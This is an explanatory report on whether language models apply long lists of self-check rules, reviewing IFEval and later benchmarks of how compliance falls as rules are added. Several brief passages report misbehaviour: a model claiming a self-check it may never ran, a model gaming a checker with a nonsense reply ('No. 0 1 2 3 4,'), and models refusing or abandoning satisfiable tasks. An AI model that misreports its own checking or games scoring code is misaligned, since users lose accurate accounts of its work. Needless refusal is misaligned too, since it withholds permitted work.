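# Do language models apply long lists of self-check rules?

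## What would it mean for a model to apply a self-check list?

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that continue text. Developers train them on a very large body of writing, then train them further to answer requests. People use them to draft letters, write code and summarise documents, and often add requirements to the task, such as staying under 200 words, using British spelling or citing nothing older than 2020. In this report, a *rule* is one requirement on an answer or on how the model produces it (researchers also write "constraint" or "instruction"). A *self-check list* is a set of rules that comes with an order to check the answer against every one of them before replying. Some of these lists contain dozens of rules.

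It is hard to tell whether a model has followed an instruction to check its answer against a list of rules. The answer can obey every rule even if the model never checked it, and the model can write that it checked when it did not.

### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). At each step, the model takes all the text so far, its *context*, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. A forty-word email takes around fifty rounds. During this process, the model can add to what it has written but cannot delete any of it.

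The context usually starts before the user's first message. A developer who builds an application on a model writes standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, and the application places them before whatever the user types. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on model training, gives a short example that includes the sentence "Follow EVERY constraint in the user's instruction EXACTLY." OpenAI calls such instructions "developer" messages and keeps the word "system" for messages that it adds itself. Long self-check lists are often part of these instructions, and the model receives them as tokens, like everything else in the context.

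Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, text in which the model works through the task before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then explained each line of the riddle to fit, although it also stated that sugar cubes are white. A system with a trace went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answered that it was a coffee bean. Users seldom see the full trace. OpenAI shows at most a summary of its models' traces, so a person who asks for a check often can't verify that the model did it.

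### Where a rule can act

A rule can do its work while the model is writing. With "use no commas" in the context, a comma becomes less probable at every step, and a full stop or the word "and" becomes more probable. No comparison of a text with a rule has happened; the rule has changed the odds on each word. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, makes this influence measurable. One of its procedures computes the probabilities for the next token twice, once from the request alone and once from the request with the instruction, and then mixes the two:

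P(next token) ∝ P(without instruction)^(1−α) × P(with instruction)^α

At α = 1 the instruction has its ordinary influence; lower values weaken it and higher values exaggerate it. The experiment used 541 test prompts whose rules a program can check. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, passed 9.6% of them when it was not given the rules, 21.4% at α = 0.5, 72.5% at α = 1 and 78.0% at α = 1.5. Compliance rose eightfold without the model ever testing a finished text.

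A model can also use its reasoning trace to write a draft, count the words, look for commas and fix any problems before starting the answer that the user will read. How often models do this, and whether it changes the answer, are empirical questions.

A model can also apply a rule after the answer is written. In a *second-pass check*, someone gives the finished text back to the model, or to another model, and asks it to test the text against the rule and revise it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar setting, in which the conversation already contains a reply to a task and the user's next message asks the model to rewrite that reply to comply with a rule.

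A model that answers directly, without writing a trace first, cannot literally obey an order to check its answer before replying, because no answer exists when it writes its first word. The order can still influence the odds on each word, as any other sentence in the context can, and may make the model write more carefully. But if the model notices a mistake halfway through, the mistake is already in the reply. In an example from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the user asks for the capital of Australia, and one sample reply names Sydney, continues "Wait, no", and then gives Canberra. OpenAI classes this as a minor issue, better than leaving the error and worse than not making it. A late correction doesn't help with a rule against commas, since the comma is still there. The problem is less widespread now that the strongest models can write a trace first. OpenAI's *Model Release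 Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models".

A model can plan ahead without having a draft. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced the computations inside one of its models and found that it chose possible rhymes in advance and then wrote the line to end on one of them. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a case in which the word "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line meant to rhyme with "grab it". One of the researchers gives a smaller example in the LessWrong discussion *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. To begin the answer "An astronomer" with "An" rather than "A", the model must already have chosen the noun. So a rule about how a text ends can influence how it begins. But a planned rhyme is much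 less than a draft, and the model can't count the words of a text when it has planned only the ending.

### Recalling, satisfying, testing and reporting

Suppose an office manager tells a model to write an email about a rescheduled meeting and check it against six rules before replying.

1. Use at most 40 words.
2. Use no commas.
3. Give the new day and time in the first sentence.
4. Do not use the word "unfortunately".
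5. End with the exact sentence "Reply by Thursday."
6. Keep the tone courteous.

The model returns this email:

> The budget meeting has moved to Monday at 2 pm. Please bring your team's figures, a laptop and any open questions. The room stays the same. Thank you for being so flexible about the change. Reply by Thursday.

Underneath, it adds that it has checked the email against all six rules.

The email has 38 words and one comma, after "figures", so it breaks rule 2. If the manager asks what the rules were, the model may well repeat rule 2 word for word. That would show *recall*, the ability to restate a rule, but the email would still contain the comma.

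Whether an answer satisfies a rule, which researchers call *adherence*, depends only on its text. The email satisfies rule 4, but many emails about moved meetings leave out "unfortunately" when nobody has forbidden it. The model may therefore have met the rule by luck, and the text can't show whether it did. To estimate the role of luck, researchers can remove the rules and measure how often answers still pass. *DIAL* reports this comparison for six small models. Without the rules, between 8.5% and 10.0% of answers passed every test that applied to them, compared with between 53.4% and 83.4% with the rules in place. Luck therefore explains a small part of the success on those prompts. It would explain much more on a list full of prohibitions like rule 4, because the model would rarely have done the forbidden things anyway.

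*Testing* means comparing a text with a rule. In its reasoning trace, a model might count 38 words in the draft, note that the limit is 40 and move on. If the reply doesn't mention this, the model has tested rule 1 without reporting it. If the model notes the comma after "figures" but leaves the email unchanged, it has tested rule 2 and still broken it. A model can also test a rule and later fail to recall it. For example, it might count the words of an email early in a long conversation, then leave out the word limit when asked to list its rules fifty messages later.

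The line under the email is a *claimed self-audit*, a statement by the model that it has checked its answer or followed a procedure. The model writes that line token by token, just as it writes the email, and after a prompt that orders a check, a sentence announcing the check is a likely way to finish. The model can therefore write the line without having checked anything. The reader knows from the comma that the statement is unreliable for rule 2, but not why. The model may have looked for commas and missed one, or it may never have looked, and the manager gets the same email in either case.

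A researcher can find out whether a model remembers the rules by asking it, and whether it followed them by inspecting the email. Neither method shows that the model checked the email against the rules. To establish that, the researcher has to read the model's reasoning trace, or change the conditions and see whether the answer changes.

### Scoring the email

A few lines of ordinary code can check rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 by counting the words, searching for a comma, searching for a forbidden word, and comparing the last sentence with a fixed string. This is a *programmatic check*. Code can also check rule 3, but it needs more care, because a program that looks for "2 pm" will miss "2 p.m." and "14:00". Rule 6 is about courtesy, which has no fixed string, so the decision needs a person or a *judge model*, which is a language model that receives the answer and the rule and returns a verdict. People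 do not always agree about such rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study with a long review of earlier tests, notes that the experts who labelled answers for one benchmark of this type agreed with each other in 85% of cases. Judge models also make errors. In one comparison that the paper cites, a judge passed 66% of ten-rule answers, while code passed 21%.

If a judge finds the email courteous, the email satisfies five of the six rules. The *per-rule pass rate* is the share of rules that an answer satisfies, averaged over all answers, so for this one email it is 83%. The *all-rules pass rate* is the share of answers that satisfy every rule, so here it is zero. If the model writes a second email that satisfies all six rules, the per-rule rate rises to 92% and the all-rules rate to 50%.

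The two rates can differ widely. With *n* rules on every answer and a per-rule pass rate of *p*, the all-rules rate can be as high as *p*, if every answer that fails one rule fails them all. It can be as low as 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, if the failures are spread across as many answers as possible. For six rules and a per-rule rate of 95%, the all-rules rate is between 70% and 95%. For twenty rules and the same per-rule rate, it is possible that no answer passes every rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which reports the per-rule rate as "instruction-level" accuracy and the all-rules rate as "prompt-level" accuracy, found that the all-rules rate fell steadily as rules were added while the per-rule rate stayed fairly high. A manager who needs an email with no faults needs to know the all-rules rate, but it is not always clear which rate a published score is.

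Rules that apply to the same text also make each other harder to follow. The sentence thanking the staff, which contributes most to meeting rule 6, uses nine of the forty words that rule 1 allows. Kutomanov objects on these grounds to tests that keep adding rules to one piece of writing, because each new rule leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others. The task itself becomes harder, so a lower score alone does not show that the model has lost track of the list.

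### IFEval and its limits

Most programmatic tests of rule-following descend from IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They used only rules that a short program can verify, because human raters are slow and expensive and their verdicts are hard to reproduce, while a judge model's verdicts are only as good as the model. The 25 types of rule include word and sentence limits, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, an answer entirely in lower case, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. Four of the six rules in the manager's list are of these types.

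Zhou and colleagues made the test's 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen rules to a basic task, using a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, having the prompts rephrased for variety, and editing the results by hand. They scored each answer twice. The strict check tests the text as written. It fails an email that ends with the required postscript in bold type, because the asterisks that mark the bold prevent a match. The loose check tries again after removing such marks, or the first line, or the last, and accepts the answer if any version passes. The email then passes, but so can an answer that is over its word limit until a line is removed. On the strict check, GPT-4 in November 2023 satisfied 83.6% of single rules and passed 76.9% of prompts in full. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, reached 55.8% and 43.1%.

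Later work found faults in some of the items. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) mentions an impossible prompt that requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas. Few prompts have this problem. A more serious weakness is that the code checks whether an answer follows the rules but not whether it does the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from IFBench, a successor to IFEval. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received a question by itself, it gave a good explanation, which judge models scored 9.33 out of 10. With an added rule that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this reply full marks, although the judges scored it 2 out of 10.

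The main trouble with using IFEval to study long self-check lists is that its prompts contain few rules. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of them have one rule, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, or about one and a half on average. More than half of the prompts therefore have no list, and their per-rule and all-rules results are the same. Even three rules are few enough for a model to satisfy as it writes, without needing a check. By comparison, Kutomanov describes a benchmark based on real applications, AgentIF, whose instructions contain 11.9 rules on average.

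High scores on IFEval have also become easy to get. Pyatkin and colleagues observed in 2025 that models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; large models have hundreds of billions) were scoring above 80%. They attributed much of this to training on the same 25 types of rule that IFEval uses. They wrote 58 new types for IFBench, on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50%. This shows that skill with familiar rules transfers poorly to unfamiliar ones. IFBench doesn't measure the effect of a long list, because each prompt has at most two rules.

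Both benchmarks also score only the finished answer. A rule such as "compare every figure with the source before you write it down" concerns how the model works, and a word counter cannot detect whether the model followed it. Even for a rule about commas, a pass is evidence only of adherence, because a model that searched its draft and removed three commas gets the same result as one that never wrote any.

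## How fast does compliance fall as rules are added?

If a model satisfies each rule on a list with the same probability *p*, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another, then it satisfies all *n* rules with probability *p*^*n*. A model that satisfies each rule 99% of the time would satisfy a full list of 100 rules in about 37% of its answers. At 95% per rule, it would satisfy a full list of 50 rules in about 8% of its answers. For a 90% chance of satisfying all 50, *p* has to be 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.998, which allows one failure in roughly 475 rules.

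All-rules pass rate if failures are independent:

| Per-rule pass rate | 6 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The table assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in a few answers, more of the remaining answers follow every rule. It also assumes that *p* stays the same as the list grows, but a model that satisfies 95% of rules given one at a time may satisfy a smaller share when given fifty at once.

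### Ten rules on the same task

*When Instructions Multiply* tests both assumptions using 216 writing tasks from IFEval and 15 of IFEval's 25 rule types. It leaves out types that conflict with many others or that models rarely satisfy even alone. Each task appears in ten versions, which have one to ten compatible rules and are otherwise identical. Code checks every rule. The ten models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the table shows six. The table's last column is the per-rule rate at ten rules, raised to the tenth power.

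| Model | All-rules rate, 1 rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | Per-rule rate, 10 rules | *p*^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 71% | 38% | 92% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% | 6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 80% | 8% | 0% | 55% | 0.3% |

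Four of these models score within a point of each other when given a single rule, but their scores range from 2% to 48% when given ten. A test with one rule is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model follows a list.

The last column is close to the observed all-rules rates, so independence is a fair approximation here. Assuming a constant *p* is much less accurate. GPT-4o satisfied 94% of rules when given one at a time, which would imply that 54% of its ten-rule answers follow every rule (0.94^10). With ten rules, its per-rule rate fell to 85%, and only 21% of its answers followed them all. The researchers made the same comparison rule by rule for six models. Multiplying the pass rates of rules tested alone gave an estimate that was off from the true ten-rule result by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points when the pass rates were measured inside ten-rule prompts.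 A developer who tests each rule separately and multiplies the results will therefore expect far too many perfect answers.

The number of rules predicts compliance well only near the list lengths used to fit the prediction, so a test with five rules can't establish the failure rate of a fifty-rule list. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, was wrong by about 2 points at ten rules based only on the length of the list, even for combinations that were not in its data. When the researchers fitted it only on lists of up to five rules, its average error at ten rules was 15 points. When they used lists of up to nine rules, the error was 3 points.

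An average per-rule rate can also hide one rule that almost always fails. In a second experiment, models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules. Given all six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied each rule 80% of the time on average. If every rule had passed independently at that rate, 26% of its programs would have satisfied all six (0.80^6), but only 1% did, mainly because of a limit of 79 characters per line. Claude kept to that limit in 97% of programs when it was the only rule but in 2% when the other five were present, so at most 2% of programs could satisfy all six. It may have broken the limit because another rule required the text of a software licence, which people often paste in long lines.

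### Up to twelve harder rules

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested newer models on less familiar rules. The benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 rule types. Some are simple, such as including a given word. Others require an exact number of words, sentences in alphabetical order, or sentences whose first letters spell a word. A typical prompt with four rules asks for a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered prompts with one to twelve rules, and code checked every rule.

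Averaged over all models, the per-rule rate with *k* rules follows the formula

per-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

According to the formula, models satisfied about 72% of rules given alone, and each added rule reduced that rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of one to eight rules and then used it to predict the rates for nine to twelve, with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The per-rule rate was 40.7% with eight rules and 29.2% with twelve. The rate of satisfying every rule fell from 70.7% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

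Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.5, the best of them, satisfied 98.4% of rules given alone, 80.2% in lists of eight and 53.0% in lists of twelve. Its all-rules rate fell below one half at seven rules, compared with six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other twelve models. Progress between versions was fast, since GPT-5.2 fell below one half at two rules.

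Some of the measured decline may come from the test itself. The program that composes the prompts draws rules at random and rejects combinations it detects as contradictory, about 32% of draws at four rules and 98% at twelve. Vasileva's description of this filter covers many conflicts, such as a required word that contains a banned letter, but leaves out others. For example, one rule type requires every sentence to begin with a given letter, which is incompatible with another that requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word such as "DREAM". If the filter lets such pairs through, some of the longer lists are impossible to follow, and the test overstates how fast compliance falls.

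The limit on output length also lowers the scores of models that write long reasoning traces, because a model that runs out of tokens before starting the essay fails nearly every rule, however well it was working through the list. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384 and came second of the fifteen, but it had come tenth with 4,096. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell below one half at three rules under the usual limit, and at five rules when Vasileva raised the limit.

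### Do failures come together?

Vasileva concludes that failures on different rules are nearly independent, and that the rate of following all the rules collapses mostly because the per-rule rates multiply. The pooled figures seem to contradict this. If failures were independent and every model and prompt had the average per-rule rate of 40.7%, the chance of satisfying eight rules would be 0.407^8, or less than 0.1%. The observed rate was 5.7%, more than seventy times as high.

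Much of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models. If one model satisfies 80% of rules and another satisfies none, their average is 40%, and 0.40^8 is 0.07%. But the better model gets 0.80^8, or 17%, of its answers entirely right, so the average across the two is 8%. The same effect appears in the fifteen real models. Raising each model's eight-rule rate to the eighth power gives 17% for GPT-5.5, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1% for each of the rest, with an average of about 1.5%. That is twenty times the pooled estimate, but only about a quarter of what Vasileva observed.

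Differences in difficulty between lists also raise the all-rules rate above *p*^*n* within a single model. Suppose each prompt contains eight rules, and the model satisfies each rule 95% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. The average per-rule rate is 72.5%, so *p*^*n* predicts 8% perfect answers, but the true figure is 33%, almost all from the easy half. Vasileva's program draws rules at random, so some of its lists are much easier than others. Differences within a list lower the rate below *p*^*n*, as happened in the Python experiment, where the hard rule and the easy ones were on the same list.

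A single fault can also break many rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most rules on the list. A text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number. Such faults lower the per-rule average without affecting other answers.

Vasileva measured how strongly failures were correlated within pairs of rules, separately for each model. A correlation of 0 means that the two failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero, which supports near-independence for pairs. However, a rule on the number of sentences and the rule on spelling a word with their first letters had a correlation of 0.50. Even small correlations can still matter over a whole list, because eight rules make 28 pairs. Claude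 Opus 4.7's per-rule rate at eight rules is 66.3%. At that rate, full independence would produce 3.7% perfect answers. A simple statistical model in which some prompts are harder than others and every pair has a correlation of 0.067 produces about 8%.

Vasileva also compares how often models follow every rule with the rate expected if they passed or failed each rule independently. The observed rate is higher at nearly every list length, by 26 points at one rule and by about 1 point at twelve. The gap at one rule can't come from a link between rules, because there is only one. It probably arises because the expected rate is calculated from pass rates averaged over all list lengths, which are lower than the rate for a rule given alone. The comparison therefore overstates how far the models exceed the expected rate on short lists.

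Multiplying per-rule compliance rates gives a usable estimate of how often a model follows every rule, provided the rates were measured on that model, with that kind of list and under the same load. With an average rate taken over many models and lists, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of seventy.

### The point where perfect answers stop

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used longer lists of easier rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were the same on every list: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or forbade a particular word. Each model wrote 160 essays for every list length, spread across four formats and two placements of the rules. The table gives the share of essays that satisfied every rule.

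| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav describes compliance as at its floor for every model at 80 rules. In practice, almost no essays satisfied all 80; the exceptions were three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B.

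A model could score zero in this table and still have followed most of the rules in every essay. Eliav's paper has no table of per-rule rates by list length, but those rates could have been high. If a model had a 94% chance of following each of 80 rules, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in only about 0.7% of essays. With 160 rules, a per-rule rate of 97% gives almost the same result.

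Multiplication alone doesn't explain the zeros, however. Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% at ten rules corresponds to a per-rule rate of about 99.4%. At that rate, about 60% of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect. But the corresponding rate fell to 98.6% at 20 rules and 96.5% at 40, even though the average rule became easier. The average became easier because the five fixed rules, which Eliav considers the harder ones, make up half of the shortest list and 3% of the longest.

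The five fixed rules also raise a doubt about what the experiment measured. Eliav reports in a footnote that compliance at 80 rules stays at the floor even when only those five are scored. On the ten-rule lists, Sonnet 5 satisfied all five at least 93.8% of the time. If the longer lists had caused only scattered failures, most essays would still have passed these five rules (77% of them at a 95% pass rate per rule, for example). Something in the longer lists must have made at least one of the five fail nearly every time. The word count is an obvious candidate, because each additional word the essay must include takes up some of its limited length.

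It is therefore unclear whether the longest lists can be satisfied at all. Eliav reports no check that the rules on a list are compatible, and gives neither the word-count range nor the share of rules that required a word. The four perfect essays prove that at least some lists of 80 rules can be satisfied, but there is no such proof for lists of 120 or 160. If a person or model wrote a text that passed one of those lists, it would show that the tested models had failed at a possible task. Until then, the results up to 40 rules are better evidence, because they show a steep decline in models from 2026 while perfect answers were still fairly common.

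### Hundreds and thousands of required words

Models followed far more rules in a test where every rule has the same simple form. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, such as "customer" or "revenue". The words must appear exactly as given, so "customers" does not count as "customer". The score is the share of the words that appear, which is a per-rule pass rate. The best of 20 models from seven companies included 68% of the words when the list had 500. That report omitted about 160 words, so it would score zero if it had to follow every rule.

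Kutomanov lists three shapes of decline. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write reasoning traces, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in a roughly straight line. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, losing most of their accuracy early and less with each further step. A fixed percentage loss per added rule, as in Vasileva's formula, fits only the exponential shape. If a model has a threshold, good results at 50 and 100 rules don't predict how it will do at 200.

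The 68% figure is out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models were still available, and their new scores were within 3 points of the old ones on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

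Several failures on the longest lists had little to do with forgetting a rule. Gemini used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with so many required terms was not practical. A safety filter blocked Claude's replies when the random words included dangerous-sounding combinations, until Arize removed such words from the vocabulary. The results for GPT-5.5 rest on only 92 calls, so the exact point at which each curve bends is uncertain, but the overall improvement is much too large for that to matter.

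Arize takes these scores as evidence that developers can now put thousands of instructions in one file, but acknowledges that including words is only a stand-in for other kinds of instruction. Including a word is easier than following some other instructions, because nothing the model writes later can undo it, whereas the model can break a length limit or a ban on a letter at any point up to the last word. The report can also grow with the list, so the model doesn't have to fit the words into a limited space, as it would in a short essay.

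### Separating the model from the task

Kutomanov's objection that added rules make the task itself harder has experimental support. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes an important part of the decline to this effect. The paper develops a score for the tension between rules and applies it to lists of up to ten. Tension rises as the list grows, which helps explain why compliance falls. Two lists of ten rules can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how compatible the rules are.

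Kutomanov tried to remove this tension altogether by giving the model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each requiring it to replace every instance of one word with another, such as "stone" with "window". Each rule governs different words of the output, so following one never makes another harder. Each task has exactly one right answer, which a program computes. Adding rules doesn't shrink the set of acceptable answers, so a decline in compliance must come from the model.

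GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still complied less as rules were added. Kutomanov sent it 2,958 requests containing 642,430 words to replace, and estimated how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words that need replacing and the position of the word. From these estimates, Kutomanov calculated an *instruction capacity*, the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level. At 95%, the capacity was 37 to 38 rules, but about half that, 18 to 19, when every word in the text needed replacing.

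This is good evidence that a model's compliance falls as a list grows, even when the rules never conflict. But it covers only one model, which was already old in 2026, and its rules differ greatly from those on a real self-check list, so the number 37 has no direct use for anyone writing one. A 95% success rate per rule also permits many errors. If each of 37 rules applied to a single word, and failures were independent, about 15% of the texts would be free of mistakes.

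### Why the published limits range from six to thousands

Vasileva and Arize both tested GPT-5.5. It could not handle seven rules in one experiment but handled 5,000 in the other. These results are compatible because the experiments used different rules and defined success differently.

| Experiment | Rules | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 36 types, many about the form of the whole text | Every rule | GPT-5.5 below 50% at 7 rules |
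| *When Instructions Multiply* | 15 compatible types from IFEval | Every rule | o3-mini at 78% with 10 rules |
| Eliav | Five rules of form, the rest about single words | Every rule | No model above 2% at 80 rules |
| Kutomanov | Word replacements | Share of replacements | GPT-4o mini at 95% with 37–38 rules |
| Arize | Required words | Share of rules | GPT-5.5 at 99% with 5,000 rules |

The limits depend heavily on the criterion. Vasileva sets GPT-5.5's limit at seven rules because fewer than half of its answers satisfied every rule at that point. Its per-rule compliance rate never fell below one half, even at twelve rules. Conversely, a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, so a typical report of that length would fail if it had to satisfy every rule.

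The difficulty of the rules explains most of the remaining variation. With 500 required words, the newer models Arize tested scored 100%, which satisfies both criteria. With seven of Vasileva's rules, GPT-5.5 satisfied 83.8% of them, which is poor by either criterion. The number of rules is therefore a weak guide to a list's difficulty unless the reader also knows what the rules require. The room allowed for output also affected results on both short and long lists. It changed Claude Opus 4.7's rank on lists of at most twelve rules and ended Gemini 3.1 Pro's run on lists of more than 5,000 words.

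Lists from working applications resemble Vasileva's prompts more than Arize's, because they mix rules of different kinds. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and contain about a dozen rules on format, content, style and tool use. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. If twelve rules were independent, 30% would correspond to following each one about 90% of the time. AdvancedIF, a later benchmark in the same review, has 1,645 expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 77.9% of them. A judge model graded the responses, and its verdicts on single criteria often differed from the experts', so the true rate could be noticeably different.

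The newest of these measurements date from July 2026. Models released since then probably manage longer lists, given that GPT-5.2 fell below one half at two of Vasileva's rules and GPT-5.5 at seven, but how much longer is unknown. A model that satisfies 99% of the rules on a hundred-rule list would still break at least one in most of its answers.

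## Which rules are broken first?

Pass rates vary greatly by rule. In Vasileva's experiment with lists of one to twelve rules, models kept a forbidden word out of 90% of their answers but avoided repeating any word in only 28%. Pass rates also fall much more for some rules than for others as the list grows.

### Including a word and counting words

Vasileva sorts the 36 rule types into eight groups. Structural rules set the size and layout of the text, such as its exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Lexical rules concern particular words or letters. Because some rules are hard even alone, Vasileva divides each rule's pass rate on longer lists by its pass rate as the only rule, so every rule starts at 100%. Each rule added to the list lowers this figure by about 7.3 points for structural rules and about 3.6 for lexical rules, so the figure falls about twice as fast for structural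 rules (the 95% confidence interval is 1.9 to 2.3 times).

Rules in the same group can fail at different rates, however. Among the lexical rules, the pass rate for making the first letters of the sentences spell a word had fallen by half once the list had six rules. The pass rate for including certain words never fell by half, even with twelve rules. The spelling rule constrains every sentence, while each required word only has to appear once.

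Vasileva measures this difference with partial credit. If a rule requires exactly 50 words, a text of 48 words fails but earns about 96% credit. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average credit and calls the result the comprehension-maintenance gap. A large gap means that models often come close to satisfying the rule, which suggests that they understood it but made a mistake while writing. The figures below are averages over all models and list lengths.

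| Rule | Pass rate | Average partial credit | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the given words | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| Use no digits | 83% | 99% | 16 |
| Avoid a given letter | 51% | nearly 100% | 49 |
| Keep every word within a length range | 47% | 97% | 50 |
| Use no word twice | 28% | 79% | 50 |

As lists grew, pass rates tended to fall faster for rules with larger gaps (the rank correlation is −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect relationship). A rule's difficulty when given alone predicted its decline almost as well (0.57), so it is unclear how much the gap adds. The ban on a letter was an exception. It had one of the largest gaps but kept 95% of its original pass rate on lists of eight or more rules. When models broke it, 71% of the first violations came in the first fifth of the text. Models usually either used the letter early or avoided it throughout, so a longer list had little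 effect.

Some high pass rates also overstate how useful the answers are to the user. One rule requires a certain number of code blocks, but the blocks were empty in 82% of the answers that passed, including all of GPT-5.5's.

### When two rules cannot both hold

Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts that no text can satisfy, to see which rule they would break. In some of these prompts, two rules directly conflict.

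| Conflict | Usually kept | Usually broken |
|---|---|---|
| A required word contains a banned letter | Required word (73–100%) | Letter ban (0–7%) |
| The text must contain numbers as digits, but no digits | No digits (84–91%) | Required numbers (0–4%) |
| Sentences must alternate between short and long, but also change length steadily in one direction | Alternation (56%) | Steady change (7%) |
| The letter "r" is banned, but every item in a sorting puzzle contains it | Correct order (33%) | Letter ban (7%) |

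Models don't generally favor prohibitions over requirements, or the reverse, since they usually keep the ban on digits and usually break the ban on a letter. Vasileva suggests that in conflicts like the last one, models keep the rule that took more planning, but the evidence is two pairs of rules with three prompts each. Much of the table needs no such explanation, because an essay written without these rules would probably contain no digits, vary its sentence lengths and use most letters of the alphabet.

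The other 389 prompts contain longer lists of rules that cannot all be followed at once. On these prompts, the models mostly followed the rules that are easy anyway. They left out a forbidden word at least 90% of the time, but hit an exact character count at most 7% of the time.

### One section or the whole text

Models can do worse on a few rules about a whole document than on dozens of rules that each apply to one section. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to draft documents. In most tasks, the model received an outline, and each rule applied to one section. For example, one task asked for a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships, written in German and containing the word "tournament" at least three times. The remaining tasks had no outline, and every rule applied to the whole document. Code checked some rules and a judge model checked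 the others. Each score is the weighted share of rules satisfied, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Rules tied to sections | Rules on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
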